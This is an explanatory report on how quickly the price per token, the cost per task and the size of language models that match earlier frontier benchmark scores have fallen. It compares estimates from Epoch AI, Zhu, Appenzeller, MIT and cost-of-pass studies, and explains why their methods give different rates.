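# The falling cost and size of language models that match earlier frontier capability

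## What does it mean to match an earlier model at lower cost or smaller size?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell access to these models. Since 2022, the most capable model has typically been expensive, but a year or two later another model, often much smaller and often from a different company, gets the same score on the same test for a small fraction of the price. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI progress, used data up to February 2025 to estimate that the price of reaching a given score fell by between 9× and 900× a year, depending on the test and the score. The choice of what counts as a match therefore affects the estimate almost as much as the data do.

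### How companies sell language models

A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers (usually billions of them) that its developer sets by training it on large amounts of text. Running the trained model to produce answers is called inference, and it takes computing time on every request. Customers pay for inference, and the developer can recover the cost of training only through those charges.

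Sellers price the use of language models by the token, which is a word or a piece of one. The investment firm BOND cites OpenAI's rule of thumb that 100 tokens make about 75 English words, so a million tokens come to roughly 750,000 words. Sellers quote one price per million input tokens (the text a customer sends) and another, usually higher, per million output tokens (the text the model writes). To compare models on a single number, Epoch AI averages the two prices, giving input three times the weight of output. A model priced at $1 for input and $5 for output then has a blended price of $2. This weighting suits a customer who sends long documents and wants short replies. A customer who receives three output tokens for every input token would pay an average of $4 per million tokens for the same model.

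Many customers also pay less than the list price. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) mentions discounts for text that the seller has already processed and stored, work submitted in batches, committed spending and large enterprise contracts. Public records do not show these discounts, and if they grew over time, the prices customers paid fell faster than list prices. The list price itself can be ambiguous, since one model in Zhu's data had three prices at release, depending on where a customer bought it.

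A frontier model is one of the most capable available at a given date, so GPT-4 was a frontier model in March 2023 but no longer is. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, such as those in Meta's Llama series. Any company with suitable hardware can host it and set its own price. Epoch AI uses the median price across hosts for such models, unless the developer sells access itself. Some open-weight models are small enough to run on a personal computer. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less on several measures.

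### Price per token, cost per task and parameter count

People who say that a model has become "cheaper" or "more efficient" may have any of three quantities in mind. The price per token is what the seller lists. The cost per task is that price multiplied by the number of tokens the model uses to finish a piece of work. The parameter count is the size of the model, which largely determines how much memory it needs. The three often move together, but they don't have to. Here is an invented case in which a newer model matches an older one's test score:

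| | Older model | Newer model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 200 billion | 40 billion | 5× smaller |
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $2 | 5× cheaper |
| Tokens used per question | 1,000 | 20,000 | 20× more |
| Cost per question | $0.01 | $0.04 | 4× dearer |

The newer model in the table is a reasoning model, which its developer trained to write out long intermediate working before it answers, and the customer pays for that working too. Each token costs a fifth as much, but the model uses twenty times as many, so each question costs four times as much. Someone who compared only token prices would report a large saving. They could also make the opposite error, because a model with expensive tokens can cost less per question if it uses few of them.

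Epoch AI left reasoning models out of its price-per-token trends for this reason. Later measurements have moved towards cost per task. *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a results page from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, lists each model's average cost per question, split into input, stored input, reasoning and answer tokens. Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026) also tracks the cost of reaching a given level of performance.

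Size is only a rough guide to price. Within one family, price tracks size closely. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and Epoch AI lists the three at $0.10, $0.72 and $3.50 per million tokens. But the same list has DeepSeek-Coder-V2, a Chinese model with 236 billion parameters, at $0.18, a quarter of the price of the 70-billion Llama. DeepSeek's model is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of the network's parameters for each token. These active parameters are far fewer than the total, and their number determines most of the arithmetic. The total still matters to anyone running the model on their own machine, because all the parameters have to fit in memory. For many commercial models neither count is public, so studies of shrinking size rely heavily on open-weight models.

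### The tests behind the scores

"Matching" an earlier model nearly always means equalling its score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks marked in a fixed way. Four benchmarks appear often in this literature.

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice test of knowledge of dozens of school and university subjects. GPT-3, which OpenAI fully released in November 2021, scored 43.9% on it, and GPT-4 scored 86%.

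GPQA Diamond is much harder. It has 198 questions in physics, chemistry and biology. People with PhDs in the relevant field score 65%, and skilled people from other fields score 34% even with access to the web. GPT-4 scored 33%. The highest score that Artificial Analysis reports is 96.3%, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school pupils. The 2025 edition used to test models has 30 problems, so each is worth just over three percentage points. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing is very unlikely to help.

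SWE-bench Verified tests programming. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented it as a human-validated subset of an older benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a model gets the code of a real open-source project and a report of a fault in it, edits the code, and passes if the project's automatic tests then succeed. The benchmark has 500 such faults from 12 Python projects. A score depends on the model's tools and token allowance as well as the model itself, and scores rose significantly when Epoch AI upgraded its test setup in February 2026. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed", and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls it increasingly contaminated, meaning that its problems or their solutions have appeared in training data.

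### The fixed-threshold method

Most studies of falling AI prices use the same method. The researcher picks a benchmark and a score, usually the score of a well-known model at its release, then goes through later models in order of date and keeps each one that reaches the score at a new record-low price. The researcher then fits an exponential curve to these prices, which is equivalent to fitting a straight line to their logarithms, and the slope of the line gives the rate of decline. Epoch AI required at least four such models before it reported a rate, and it counted a price cut on an existing model as a new observation with a new date.

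Take a score of 86% on MMLU, the level GPT-4 set. The staircase in Epoch AI's data has five steps:

| Date | Model | MMLU score | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | 86% | $37.50 |
| 6 November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 87% | $15.00 |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | 87% | $7.50 |
| 23 May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86% | $2.19 |
| 5 February 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 88% | $0.18 |

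The price fell about 208-fold from the first row to the last, in just under 23 months. That is roughly 17-fold a year, or a halving about every three months. The curve fitted to all five rows gives about 16-fold a year.

That agreement shouldn't inspire too much confidence, because the result depends a good deal on single models and on the exact threshold. If the staircase stops at Gemini 1.5 Pro in May 2024, the rate from first row to last drops to about 11× a year. If the threshold rises by one point, to 87%, the staircase starts eight months later, with GPT-4 Turbo at $15. The price then falls 83-fold in 15 months, or about 34× a year, which is double the rate at 86%. Benchmark scores are not precise enough to support a one-point distinction. Epoch AI compared 33 of its own GPQA Diamond results with those of Artificial Analysis and found an average gap of 2.9 points, so a cheap model can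 land on either side of a threshold partly by luck.

The method also tracks only the cheapest models that reach a given score. Customers who stay with an old model may see no price drop. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, for example, cost the same as the March version. An index that follows each model's price over time, which Zhu calls a matched-model index, therefore misses most of the decline, because the cheaper capability arrives in new models. Zhu's alternative is a hedonic index, a standard tool for computers and other fast-improving goods. It relates the prices of all models on sale to their estimated capability, then estimates how the price of constant capability changes over time. Unlike a threshold study, which covers one score, it covers the whole market, but it needs a capability scale that reliably measures how far apart models are as well as how they rank.

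Size is tracked the same way as price, by finding the smallest model, measured in parameters, that reaches the score at each date. A related measure, capability density, compares a model's parameter count with the number of parameters a reference model would need for the same score.

### Converting between rates

Authors report the same kind of decline as a multiple per year, a halving time or a percentage per quarter. If a price falls from P₀ to P₁ in t years, the annual reduction factor F is

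F = (P₀ / P₁)^(1/t)

and the other two follow from it:

halving time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln F

fall per quarter, q = 1 − F^(−1/4), or in reverse, F = 1 / (1 − q)^4

For GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, P₀ / P₁ is 208 and t is 1.9 years, which gives F = 16.6 and a halving time of 3.0 months. Roodman reports an average price fall of 47% per quarter, which leaves 53% of the price after one quarter and 0.53⁴ = 7.9% after four. The price therefore falls by a factor of 1 / 0.079 = 12.7 a year, which Roodman rounds to 13.

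| Annual reduction factor | Halving time | Fall per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 4.7× | 5.4 months | 32% |
| 10.8× | 3.5 months | 45% |
| 12.7× | 3.3 months | 47% |
| 16.6× | 3.0 months | 50% |
| 75× | 1.9 months | 66% |

The choice of unit changes how a result sounds. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, find that the cost of a newly reached score falls 66% per quarter at first and 32% per quarter two years later, and they describe the later pace as half as fast. The same slowdown is sixteenfold when measured by the annual factor of decline, which drops from 75× to 4.7×, but a little under threefold when measured by halving time, which rises from 1.9 to 5.4 months.

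Annual factors are also easy to misread when the data cover less than a year. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, GPT-4o scored 79% in May 2024 at $7.50 per million tokens, and by mid-December Microsoft's Phi 4 had beaten that score at $0.12. This 62-fold price drop in seven months annualizes to more than 1,100×, a rate that would have required the price to reach about two thirds of a cent by May 2025.

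## How fast has the price per token fallen at a fixed benchmark score?

Analysts' estimates of how fast token prices were falling, made between November 2024 and March 2025, ranged from about 9× to 900× a year. Zhu, using data for January 2025 to July 2026, gets about 1.7×. Much of the spread comes from the analysts' different choices of benchmark scores, models and prices, though the periods they studied also differ.

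### The first estimates

The figure of 10× a year comes from *Welcome to LLMflation* (Appenzeller, 2024), a post for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Appenzeller looked for the cheapest model each month that reached MMLU scores of 42% and 83%, considering only OpenAI's models, Anthropic's models and Meta's Llama models as hosted by other companies. In November 2021, GPT-3 was the only publicly available model that could score 42%, and it cost $60 per million tokens. Three years later, Llama 3.2 3B, with about 3 billion parameters, reached the same score for $0.06 per million tokens, a 1,000-fold drop, or 10× a year. At 83%, the price had fallen about 62-fold since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, or roughly 12× a year.

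The lower threshold understates the improvement. Llama 3.2 3B scores 64% on MMLU in Epoch AI's data, about 20 points more than GPT-3, so buyers in 2024 got a much better model for a thousandth of the price. But Appenzeller warned that developers may have trained their models on MMLU questions, which would make cheap models look better than they are.

Stanford University's AI Index Report 2025 gave a larger figure, a 280-fold fall in the price of matching GPT-3.5's MMLU score (64.8%), from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens. People often quote this as a fall over 18 months. Epoch AI's table lists the same two prices for GPT-3.5 on 30 November 2022 and Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B on 3 October 2024, which are 22 months apart. A 280-fold fall over 22 months is about 21× a year, while over 18 months it would be about 43× a year.

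Much of the fall also came in the first 14 weeks. In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo at $2 per million tokens, a tenth of the GPT-3.5 price. Measured from that release, the price fell 29-fold in 19 months, or about 8× a year.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also gave a rate of 10× every 12 months for "a given level of AI" in the essay *Three Observations* (February 2025). His example was a drop of about 150× in the price per token from GPT-4 in early 2023 to GPT-4o in mid-2024. Epoch AI's list prices show only a fivefold drop, from $37.50 per million tokens for GPT-4 to $7.50 for GPT-4o on its release in May 2024. Altman may have had GPT-4o mini in mind, a cheaper model that OpenAI released that July at $0.26, or 144 times less than GPT-4. GPT-4o mini matched GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond but not on MMLU, so whether it offered the same level of AI depends on the test. Neither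 pair of models illustrates 10× a year well, since the price fell at a rate of about 4× a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4o and about 40× a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4o mini.

### Epoch AI's study of six benchmarks

Epoch AI's March 2025 study was much broader, and it chose score thresholds by a rule rather than by hand. Whenever a model beat all earlier models on a benchmark, its score became a threshold. For each threshold, Epoch AI found the successive record-low prices and fitted an exponential curve to them, which fitted much better than a straight line.

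The six benchmarks were MMLU, GPQA Diamond, MATH-500, MATH level 5 (a harder set of mathematics problems), HumanEval (a programming test) and Chatbot Arena. In Chatbot Arena, people compare two chatbots' answers, and their votes give each model a chess-style rating.

Twenty-one combinations of benchmark and threshold had the required four models or more. The rates ran from 9× to 900× a year, with a median of 50×. The fitted prices that Epoch AI published imply these annual reduction factors for 18 of the 21:

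| Score to match | MMLU | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 | MATH level 5 | HumanEval | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 9× | – | 18× | – | 9× | 10× |
| GPT-4 (early to mid-2023) | 16× | 42× | – | 73× | 37× | 76× |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 36× | 46× | 170× | 160× | – | 250× |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | – | 860× | 700× | 700× | – | 180× |

The other three are GPT-3's MMLU score at 12×, GPT-3.5's MMLU score at 16×, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's GPQA Diamond score at about 250×. Epoch AI rounds 42× to 40× and 860× to 900×.

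The 40× figure, for GPT-4's level on GPQA Diamond, is the one that Epoch AI used as its leading example. It rests on six models:

| Date | Model | GPQA Diamond score | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | 33% | $37.50 |
| 6 November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | $15.00 |
| 26 February 2024 | Mistral Large | 36% | $6.00 |
| 4 March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 33% | $0.50 |
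| 10 May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | $0.13 |
| 13 December 2024 | Phi 4 | 53% | $0.12 |

The price fell twelvefold in one week, between Mistral Large and Claude 3 Haiku, whose score barely met the threshold. It then hardly changed over the last seven months in the table. A curve fitted to only the first five rows shows the price falling by a factor of about 75 a year. The threshold is also partly an assumption, because Epoch AI had no GPQA Diamond result for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and used the June version's score instead. The two versions had performed similarly on other tests.

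Epoch AI also checked six of its trends against the full cost of running the benchmark, in case the later models reached their scores by writing longer answers. The costs fell at similar rates. The largest gap was for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's level on GPQA Diamond, where the price per token fell 400× a year and the cost of running the benchmark fell 200×.

### Why the rates run from 9× to 900×

In most columns of the table of rates, the price declines get faster from top to bottom. The price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo's rating in Chatbot Arena fell by 10× a year, GPT-4's by 76× and GPT-4 Turbo's by 250×. One reason is that the rule sets each threshold at the score of a newly released record-holder, when the price of that score is at its highest. Roodman and Bye, who found the same steep early fall in the cost of reaching a score, suggest that a company can charge a premium for a new level of performance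 only until competitors catch up.

All 21 curves end at a model that costs between $0.07 and $0.18 per million tokens, but their starting prices range from $2 to $60. The rate of decline therefore depends mainly on how far the price had to fall to reach this bottom tier and how long it took. The price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo's MMLU score fell from $2 to $0.07 in 19 months, and the price of matching GPT-4o's GPQA Diamond score fell from $7.50 to $0.12 in seven months. Large drops over periods as short as seven months produce very high annual rates.

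They also make the result depend heavily on single models. The 900× rate comes from four models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Phi 4. Without Phi 4, a small Microsoft model, the next record lows would have been DeepSeek-V3 at $0.48 and Gemini 2.0 Flash at $0.18, and the same fit would give about 150× a year. The two 700× rates also start with GPT-4o and end with Phi 4. At GPT-4's level, including Phi 4 lowers the rate from 75× to about 40×, because Gemini 1.5 Flash already offered that level at nearly the same price.

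The 21 rates are not independent measurements, because they draw on only 36 distinct prices. Phi 4 is the last model on nine of the curves, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B on six and Gemini 2.0 Flash on four.

Some benchmarks are harder for cheap models than others. The price of matching GPT-4, which cost $37.50, fell 16× a year on MMLU and 76× a year in Chatbot Arena. By May 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash had beaten GPT-4's Arena rating at $0.13, but no model in the data matched GPT-4's MMLU score for less than $2 until Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025.

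Epoch AI acknowledges that the rate varies greatly with the threshold, and that the fastest declines are recent and may not last. It also lists noisy scores and training on benchmark questions as limitations, and says that developers' use of benchmark knowledge in training seems to have become more common since 2024. It doesn't discuss how much one model can change a curve fitted to four models. It argues that any cheaper models missing from its data are unlikely to change the trends much, because the cheapest models tend to be well known. The Phi 4 example is a reason to doubt that argument for the short curves.

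Epoch AI attributes the fastest rates to a general speedup in price cuts. When it dropped all data from before January 2024, the median rate rose from 50× to 200× a year, and rates rose overall even for scores that models had first reached before 2024. This is decent evidence that prices fell faster in 2024, and newly set thresholds alone can't explain the increase. But dropping the early data also shortens the curves, which causes the problems just described, and not every rate rose. For GPT-4's level on GPQA Diamond, the prices from 2024 alone give about 25× a year, less than the full series.

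### The decline since January 2025

If 2024 was an acceleration, it doesn't seem to have lasted, at least for list prices per token. Zhu combined 21,024 listed prices with a capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores, and used them to estimate a hedonic index for the whole market. The core of it is a regression:

log(price) = α + β × capability + month effect + error

Here β is the extra amount that sellers charge for a more capable model, and the month effects measure how the price of a fixed level of capability changes. Zhu re-estimated the equation over a moving 13-month window because β fell over time.

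The index fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026 (0.51 a year in natural logarithms), with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. Handling errors in the capability scale differently, or leaving out benchmarks that may have leaked into training data, gives central estimates between 29% and 59% a year. The fastest of these is equivalent to only a 2.4-fold reduction a year.

The average listed price rose by about 7% a year over this period, but the average model on sale also became much more capable. Valued at the market price of capability, that improvement was equivalent to a fall of 0.58 a year in the logarithm of price. Subtracting the 0.07 rise in listed prices leaves a net fall of 0.51 a year.

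A hedonic index measures something broader than Epoch AI did, which explains some of the gap. But Zhu also tracked the lowest price among models above a fixed level of capability, which is much closer to the threshold method. For models above the January 2025 median, that price fell by about 37% a year, or 1.6×. For models above the 75th percentile, it fell by about 57% a year, or 2.3×, though this estimate is very uncertain. Both declines are far slower than 10× a year. One likely reason is that these capability levels weren't new, so the steep early part of their price decline was over. Good models already cost well under a dollar per million tokens by early 2025.

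The later decline was as uneven as the earlier one. February and September 2025 together account for half of the fall in Zhu's index. September's drop disappears when Zhu refits the index without that month's new releases, and OpenAI's GPT-5 nano alone accounts for 43% of it. The index fell fairly rapidly over 2025 but showed no clear movement in either direction from January to July 2026, so the estimated rate of decline depends on which months are measured.

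### What list prices leave out

All of these studies use listed prices, so they leave out the discounts that many customers get. The discount for cached text, which the seller has already stored, can lower a bill considerably. The model in the earlier example costs $1 for input and $5 for output, for a blended price of $2. If the seller charges a tenth of the input price for cached text, and 90% of the input is cached, such as a long contract that the customer asks many questions about, the blended price drops to about $1.39.

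The mix of input and output tokens affects the price trend less than it affects any one customer's bill. Appenzeller took a plain average of the two prices, while Epoch AI and Zhu gave input three times the weight. Changing the weights changes the old and new prices in roughly the same proportion, unless sellers have also changed how much more they charge for output than for input. When Zhu tried different weights on the same models, the logarithm of the price fell by 0.44 a year with equal weights, 0.50 with the standard blend and 0.57 with a ten-to-one weighting.

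For open-weight models, the reported price also depends on which host is used. Appenzeller used the cheapest host and found Llama 3.2 3B at $0.06, while Epoch AI used the median across hosts, which was $0.08. Where a seller charged more for longer inputs, Epoch AI recorded only the price for the shortest inputs, so its prices can be too low for customers with very long documents.

None of the series adjusts for speed, which Epoch AI lists among the useful features that benchmark scores miss. A host can lower its costs by serving more customers at once on the same chips, but each customer then waits longer. Two hosts can therefore offer the same model at different prices without either being more efficient, and these studies would count a price cut as a pure saving even if it came with slower answers.

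The studies also give a model that hardly anyone uses the same weight as a popular one. Zhu could check the effect for only 56 models, using 2025 records from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many models. For those models, the price of constant capability fell about 7× over the year when every model counted equally, and about 21× when Zhu weighted them by the tokens customers used. The intervals are wide (3× to 16× and 5× to 58×), and customers of one marketplace may be unusually quick to switch to a cheaper model. Still, both figures are well above the 1.7× for the whole market, so people who shop around may have saved much more than average list prices suggest.

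## How fast has the cost of completing a task fallen?

The two broadest studies estimate that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls by an average of between about 5× and 13× a year. That is well below the median of 50× that Epoch AI found for token prices in March 2025, and well above Zhu's 1.7× for the whole market since then. The rate also varies widely between scores. The cost of a score that a model has only just reached falls by 30× to 75× a year, while the cost of one that many models reached long ago may fall by only 2× to 5×.

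### Why reasoning models forced a change of measure

Token prices are a good guide to the cost of a task when the models being compared write answers of similar length, but reasoning models write longer ones. In *Cost-of-Pass*, Erol, El and colleagues (2025) ran ten models on the same problems and recorded the cost of each attempt. Output tokens cost $10 per million for GPT-4o and $4.40 for o3-mini, a reasoning model. However, an attempt at a 2024 AIME problem cost about $0.02 with o3-mini and about $0.01 with GPT-4o, because o3-mini wrote so much more. The extra cost was worthwhile because o3-mini solved 77% of the problems, compared with 15% for GPT-4o.

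Token prices can also understate savings. In the same data, o1-mini and o3-mini have identical token prices, but o1-mini cost $0.07 per AIME attempt and solved 53%. OpenAI released o3-mini less than five months after o1-mini, and it cost roughly two thirds less per attempt and scored 24 points higher.

A single model can now also have several costs, because customers choose how long it reasons. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* compares five settings of that model on the Intelligence Index, the company's combined score from several benchmarks. The average task costs $1.42 at the lowest setting and $6.24 at the highest.

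The usual weighting of three input tokens to one output token also fits modern use badly. At its highest setting, GPT-6 Astra used 1.68 billion input tokens and 54 million output tokens during the test, a ratio of 31 to 1. When a model works in many steps, the seller charges for the earlier steps again as input at each new step. At $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, GPT-6 Astra's blended price per million tokens is $20 with the usual weights and about $11 at 31 to 1, before a 90% discount on stored input.

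Comparisons between companies can reverse for the same reasons. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's token prices were 2.5 times those of OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet Astra tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 for first place on the Intelligence Index at about 40% of Fable's cost per task. It also tied for first on a separate index of coding agents at about 60% of the cost, mainly because it used fewer tokens than any other agent.

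### Cost-of-pass

A cheap attempt is no bargain if it usually fails. Erol and colleagues therefore divide the cost of an attempt by the chance that it succeeds, and call the result the cost-of-pass:

cost-of-pass = cost per attempt / probability of a correct answer

The formula follows from the number of tries a customer needs. If each attempt succeeds with probability R, independently of the others, the first correct answer takes 1/R attempts on average. A model that is right a quarter of the time needs four attempts, so its cost-of-pass is four times its cost per attempt. Their AIME results give these figures:

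| Model | Cost per attempt | Problems solved | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | $0.00056 | 14.6% | $0.0038 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | $0.0011 | 33.3% | $0.0033 |
| o3-mini | $0.02 | 77.1% | $0.026 |
| o1 | $0.52 | 72.5% | $0.72 |

Llama 3.3 70B costs twice as much per attempt as GPT-4o mini but slightly less per correct answer. Its cost per correct answer is also one-eighth of o3-mini's, but that comparison is misleading because retries don't help with problems a model can't solve. A model that solves a third of the problems overall may solve some almost every time and others never, so its chance on each one isn't one in three.

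Erol and colleagues deal with this by calculating the cost separately for each problem, from eight attempts, with a human expert as the fallback. For AIME they assume the expert takes 12 minutes at $100 an hour, or $20 a problem. They take the cheapest option for each problem, model or human, and call the average over all the problems the frontier cost-of-pass. It is $10.67 per problem if Llama 3.3 70B is the only model available and $2.03 if o3-mini is, which reverses the ranking in the table. Nearly all of that money goes to the human, who does about half of the problems in Llama's case and about a tenth in o3-mini's.

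Between May 2024 and February 2025, as the ten models came out, the frontier cost-of-pass halved every 2.6 months on MATH-500 and every 7.1 months on AIME 2024, equivalent to falling 24.5× and 3.23× a year. These rates are not directly comparable with the others here because Erol and colleagues don't hold the score fixed. Much of the fall comes from new models solving problems that would otherwise have needed a $20 expert, so the rates reflect both lower prices and greater ability.

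The halving times also depend on the form of the fitted curve:

cost = a × e^(−bt) + c

The halving time describes only the first term, and the constant c can make the total fall faster or slower. GPT-4o, the first model in the series, brought the frontier cost on AIME to $14.01 in May 2024. By the end of January 2025 it was at most $2.03, the cost for o3-mini alone. That is a sevenfold drop in under nine months, or about 15× a year rather than 3.23×. On MATH-500, the cost fell from $0.96 to at most $0.21 over the same period, or at least 8× a year. The costs on the two benchmarks may therefore have fallen at much more similar rates than 24.5× and 3.23× a year.

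The comparison of model types is more reliable. Without reasoning models, the final AIME cost would have been about five times higher. Small, cheap models did the most to lower the cost of two-digit addition, which every model could do. Asking a model the same question three or four times and taking the majority answer did not lower the cost-of-pass on any of the six benchmarks.

Costs fell more slowly on tasks closer to paid work. Erol and colleagues also tried 16 airline and retail customer-service tasks from a benchmark called Tau-bench, with a human fallback at $2.06 a task. The frontier cost fell from $1.22 to $0.73 over the same period, or about 2× a year. Sixteen tasks are too few for a firm conclusion. The formula also leaves out the customer's cost of recognising a correct answer, which is reasonable for a competition problem with a known solution but much less so for customer service.

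### The MIT study

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, return to the fixed score and use many more models. The group, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, released a first version in November 2025 and revised it in March 2026. Nobody had published prices together with token counts and scores, so they combined two sources. For prices, they used the lowest that any host charged for each model, as recorded in the Internet Archive's copies of Artificial Analysis pages from April 2024 to November 2025. Token counts and scores came from Epoch AI's records of its own benchmark runs. They multiplied tokens by prices to get the cost of running a whole benchmark on each model.

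They did this for GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified and a mock version of AIME. When a model's price changed, they counted the new price as a separate observation. GPQA Diamond has the most data, with 138 observations of 93 models, and SWE-bench Verified has the least, with 21 observations of 19 models.

Their regression has the form

log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time + error

where logit(score) is the logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. This transformation stretches the scale near 100%, so that a rise from 90% to 95% counts about as much as a rise from 50% to 68%. The coefficient β₂ measures how the cost changes over time for models with the same score. If time is in years and the logarithms are natural ones, the annual reduction factor is e^(−β₂).

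The main estimates use only models on the price-performance frontier, which means that Gundlach and colleagues drop any model that an earlier one beats on both score and cost:

| Benchmark | Annual reduction factor, frontier models | 90% interval | Observations | Annual reduction factor, all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3× | 2.4× to 11.5× | 53 | 3.8× |
| Mock AIME | 11.7× | 5.3× to 25.9× | 42 | 7.0× |
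| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7× | 0.7× to 32× | 13 | 1.6× |

The intervals for GPQA Diamond and AIME both exclude a flat price, but they overlap too much to show whether costs fell faster in mathematics than in science. The SWE-bench result is close to uninformative because its interval includes a factor of 0.7, which would mean that the cost rose by more than 40% a year. The true uncertainty is probably greater than the intervals suggest, since the regression treats several prices of one model as independent observations. Gundlach and colleagues also left out price rises, which they attributed to cheap hosts dropping old models. This makes sense for measuring technical progress, but some customers faced those higher prices.

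The slower decline among all models doesn't necessarily mean the rest of the market improved less. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers had other goals, such as speed or skills these benchmarks don't test.

Their estimates are far below most of Epoch AI's March 2025 rates for token prices, and they give three reasons. One is that they count all the tokens a model uses, including its reasoning. This must matter for comparisons involving reasoning models, but Epoch AI had excluded such models. Epoch AI also checked six trends and found that the cost of running the benchmark fell at least half as fast as the price per token, so token use can't account for most of the gap between, say, 5× and 50×.

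The MIT researchers also point out that their data start in April 2024 and so miss the earliest and perhaps fastest stage of the market. That explanation doesn't fit Epoch AI's results well, because Epoch AI's rates rose when it dropped the data from before 2024. The end of the period may matter more, because Epoch AI's data stop in February 2025, soon after a run of very cheap models, while the MIT data include nine more months.

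The remaining reason is that they fitted each trend to nearly ten times as many models. This seems the most convincing reason, since Epoch AI's fastest rates came from curves with only four models. The regression also averages over all scores, old and new, whereas each of Epoch AI's curves starts at a score that had just set a record.

An average like this can hide very uneven progress. On the mock AIME, a model that cost $0.10 to run did about as well as a $1.00 model had done three months earlier.

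### Epoch AI's study of September 2026

Luke Emberson and Roodman published Epoch AI's own study of task costs on 22 September 2026. They chose five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess, and worked out the cheapest way to reach a given score at different dates over the previous three years. According to Zhu, they compared reasoning settings and token budgets as well as models. A strong model on a low setting can therefore be the cheapest way to reach a modest score. A study that tests each model at only one setting would miss that saving, which can be considerable, since GPT-6 Astra's settings alone differ more than fourfold in cost.

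The average decline was 47% a quarter, or 13× a year. Roodman and Bye, who summarise the study, put the decline at 39–43% a quarter (7–10× a year) on the game-based puzzles and 50–52% (16–19×) on mathematics. They don't explain the difference, but developers may have worked harder on mathematics, a standard test of reasoning models, than on chess. The mathematics rates are slightly above the MIT estimate for the mock AIME but well within its interval.

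The detailed data cover three years. Roodman and Bye say that coarser evidence suggests about the same rate since November 2021. This agrees with Appenzeller's estimate that the price per token of matching GPT-3's MMLU score fell 10× a year. Token prices are a reasonable proxy for task costs in that comparison because neither GPT-3 nor the small Llama model that matched it was a reasoning model. But the longer trend starts from only one model on sale in 2021, so it is much weaker evidence than the later data.

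Roodman and Bye also calculate that the cost of AI has fallen four times as fast as that of DNA sequencing, six times as fast as that of computing and 18 times as fast as that of lithium batteries. These multiples only make sense as ratios of logarithmic rates. On that scale, a price that falls one eighteenth as fast as 13× a year drops by about 13% a year.

In their leading example, the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond fell 725-fold in just under 18 months, from an average of $0.30 a question with OpenAI's o3 to $0.0004 with its GPT-5.6 Luna. The example needs a correction or at least an explanation, because they date o3's release to 31 January 2025. OpenAI released o3-mini that day, and Epoch AI's own capabilities index dates the full o3 to April 2025.

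The example's starting cost of 30 cents doesn't establish whether the model was o3-mini or o3. Erol and colleagues paid about one cent per GPQA Diamond question for o3-mini, which scored 72%, and 25 cents for o1, which scored 74%. Thirty cents looks more like the cost of a large reasoning model, although o3-mini would have cost more at a higher reasoning setting. If the example starts with o3-mini in January, the cost fell about 80× a year. If it starts with o3 in April, the same fall took about two and a half months less, so the rate was about 160× a year.

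The choice of target score affects the result even more than the choice of date. If the target had been the 72% that o3-mini reached for about a cent, the cost would have fallen 25-fold to $0.0004 over 18 months, or roughly 9× a year. The three-point difference between the two targets is about the average gap between two testers' results for the same model on this benchmark. The example fairly illustrates how steeply the cost of a new record can fall, but it should not be taken as a typical rate.

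### Do costs fall more slowly as a score gets older?

Roodman and Bye report that the rate of decline slows from 75× a year for a newly reached score to 4.7× a year two years later, which may be the most useful result for comparing studies. If a task costs $1 when a model can first do it, and the logarithmic rate of decline slows steadily between those two values, the cost falls about 38-fold in the first year, to 2.7 cents, and about 9-fold in the second, to roughly 0.3 cents. Two analysts can therefore measure the same process correctly and report different declines, about 38× if they follow new records for a year and about 9× if they start with year-old capabilities.

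Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern when they grouped models by GPQA Diamond score and fitted a separate trend to each group. The cost of running the benchmark fell 31× a year in the highest group and 1.7× a year in the lowest. Their main estimate of 5.3× therefore averages over very different rates.

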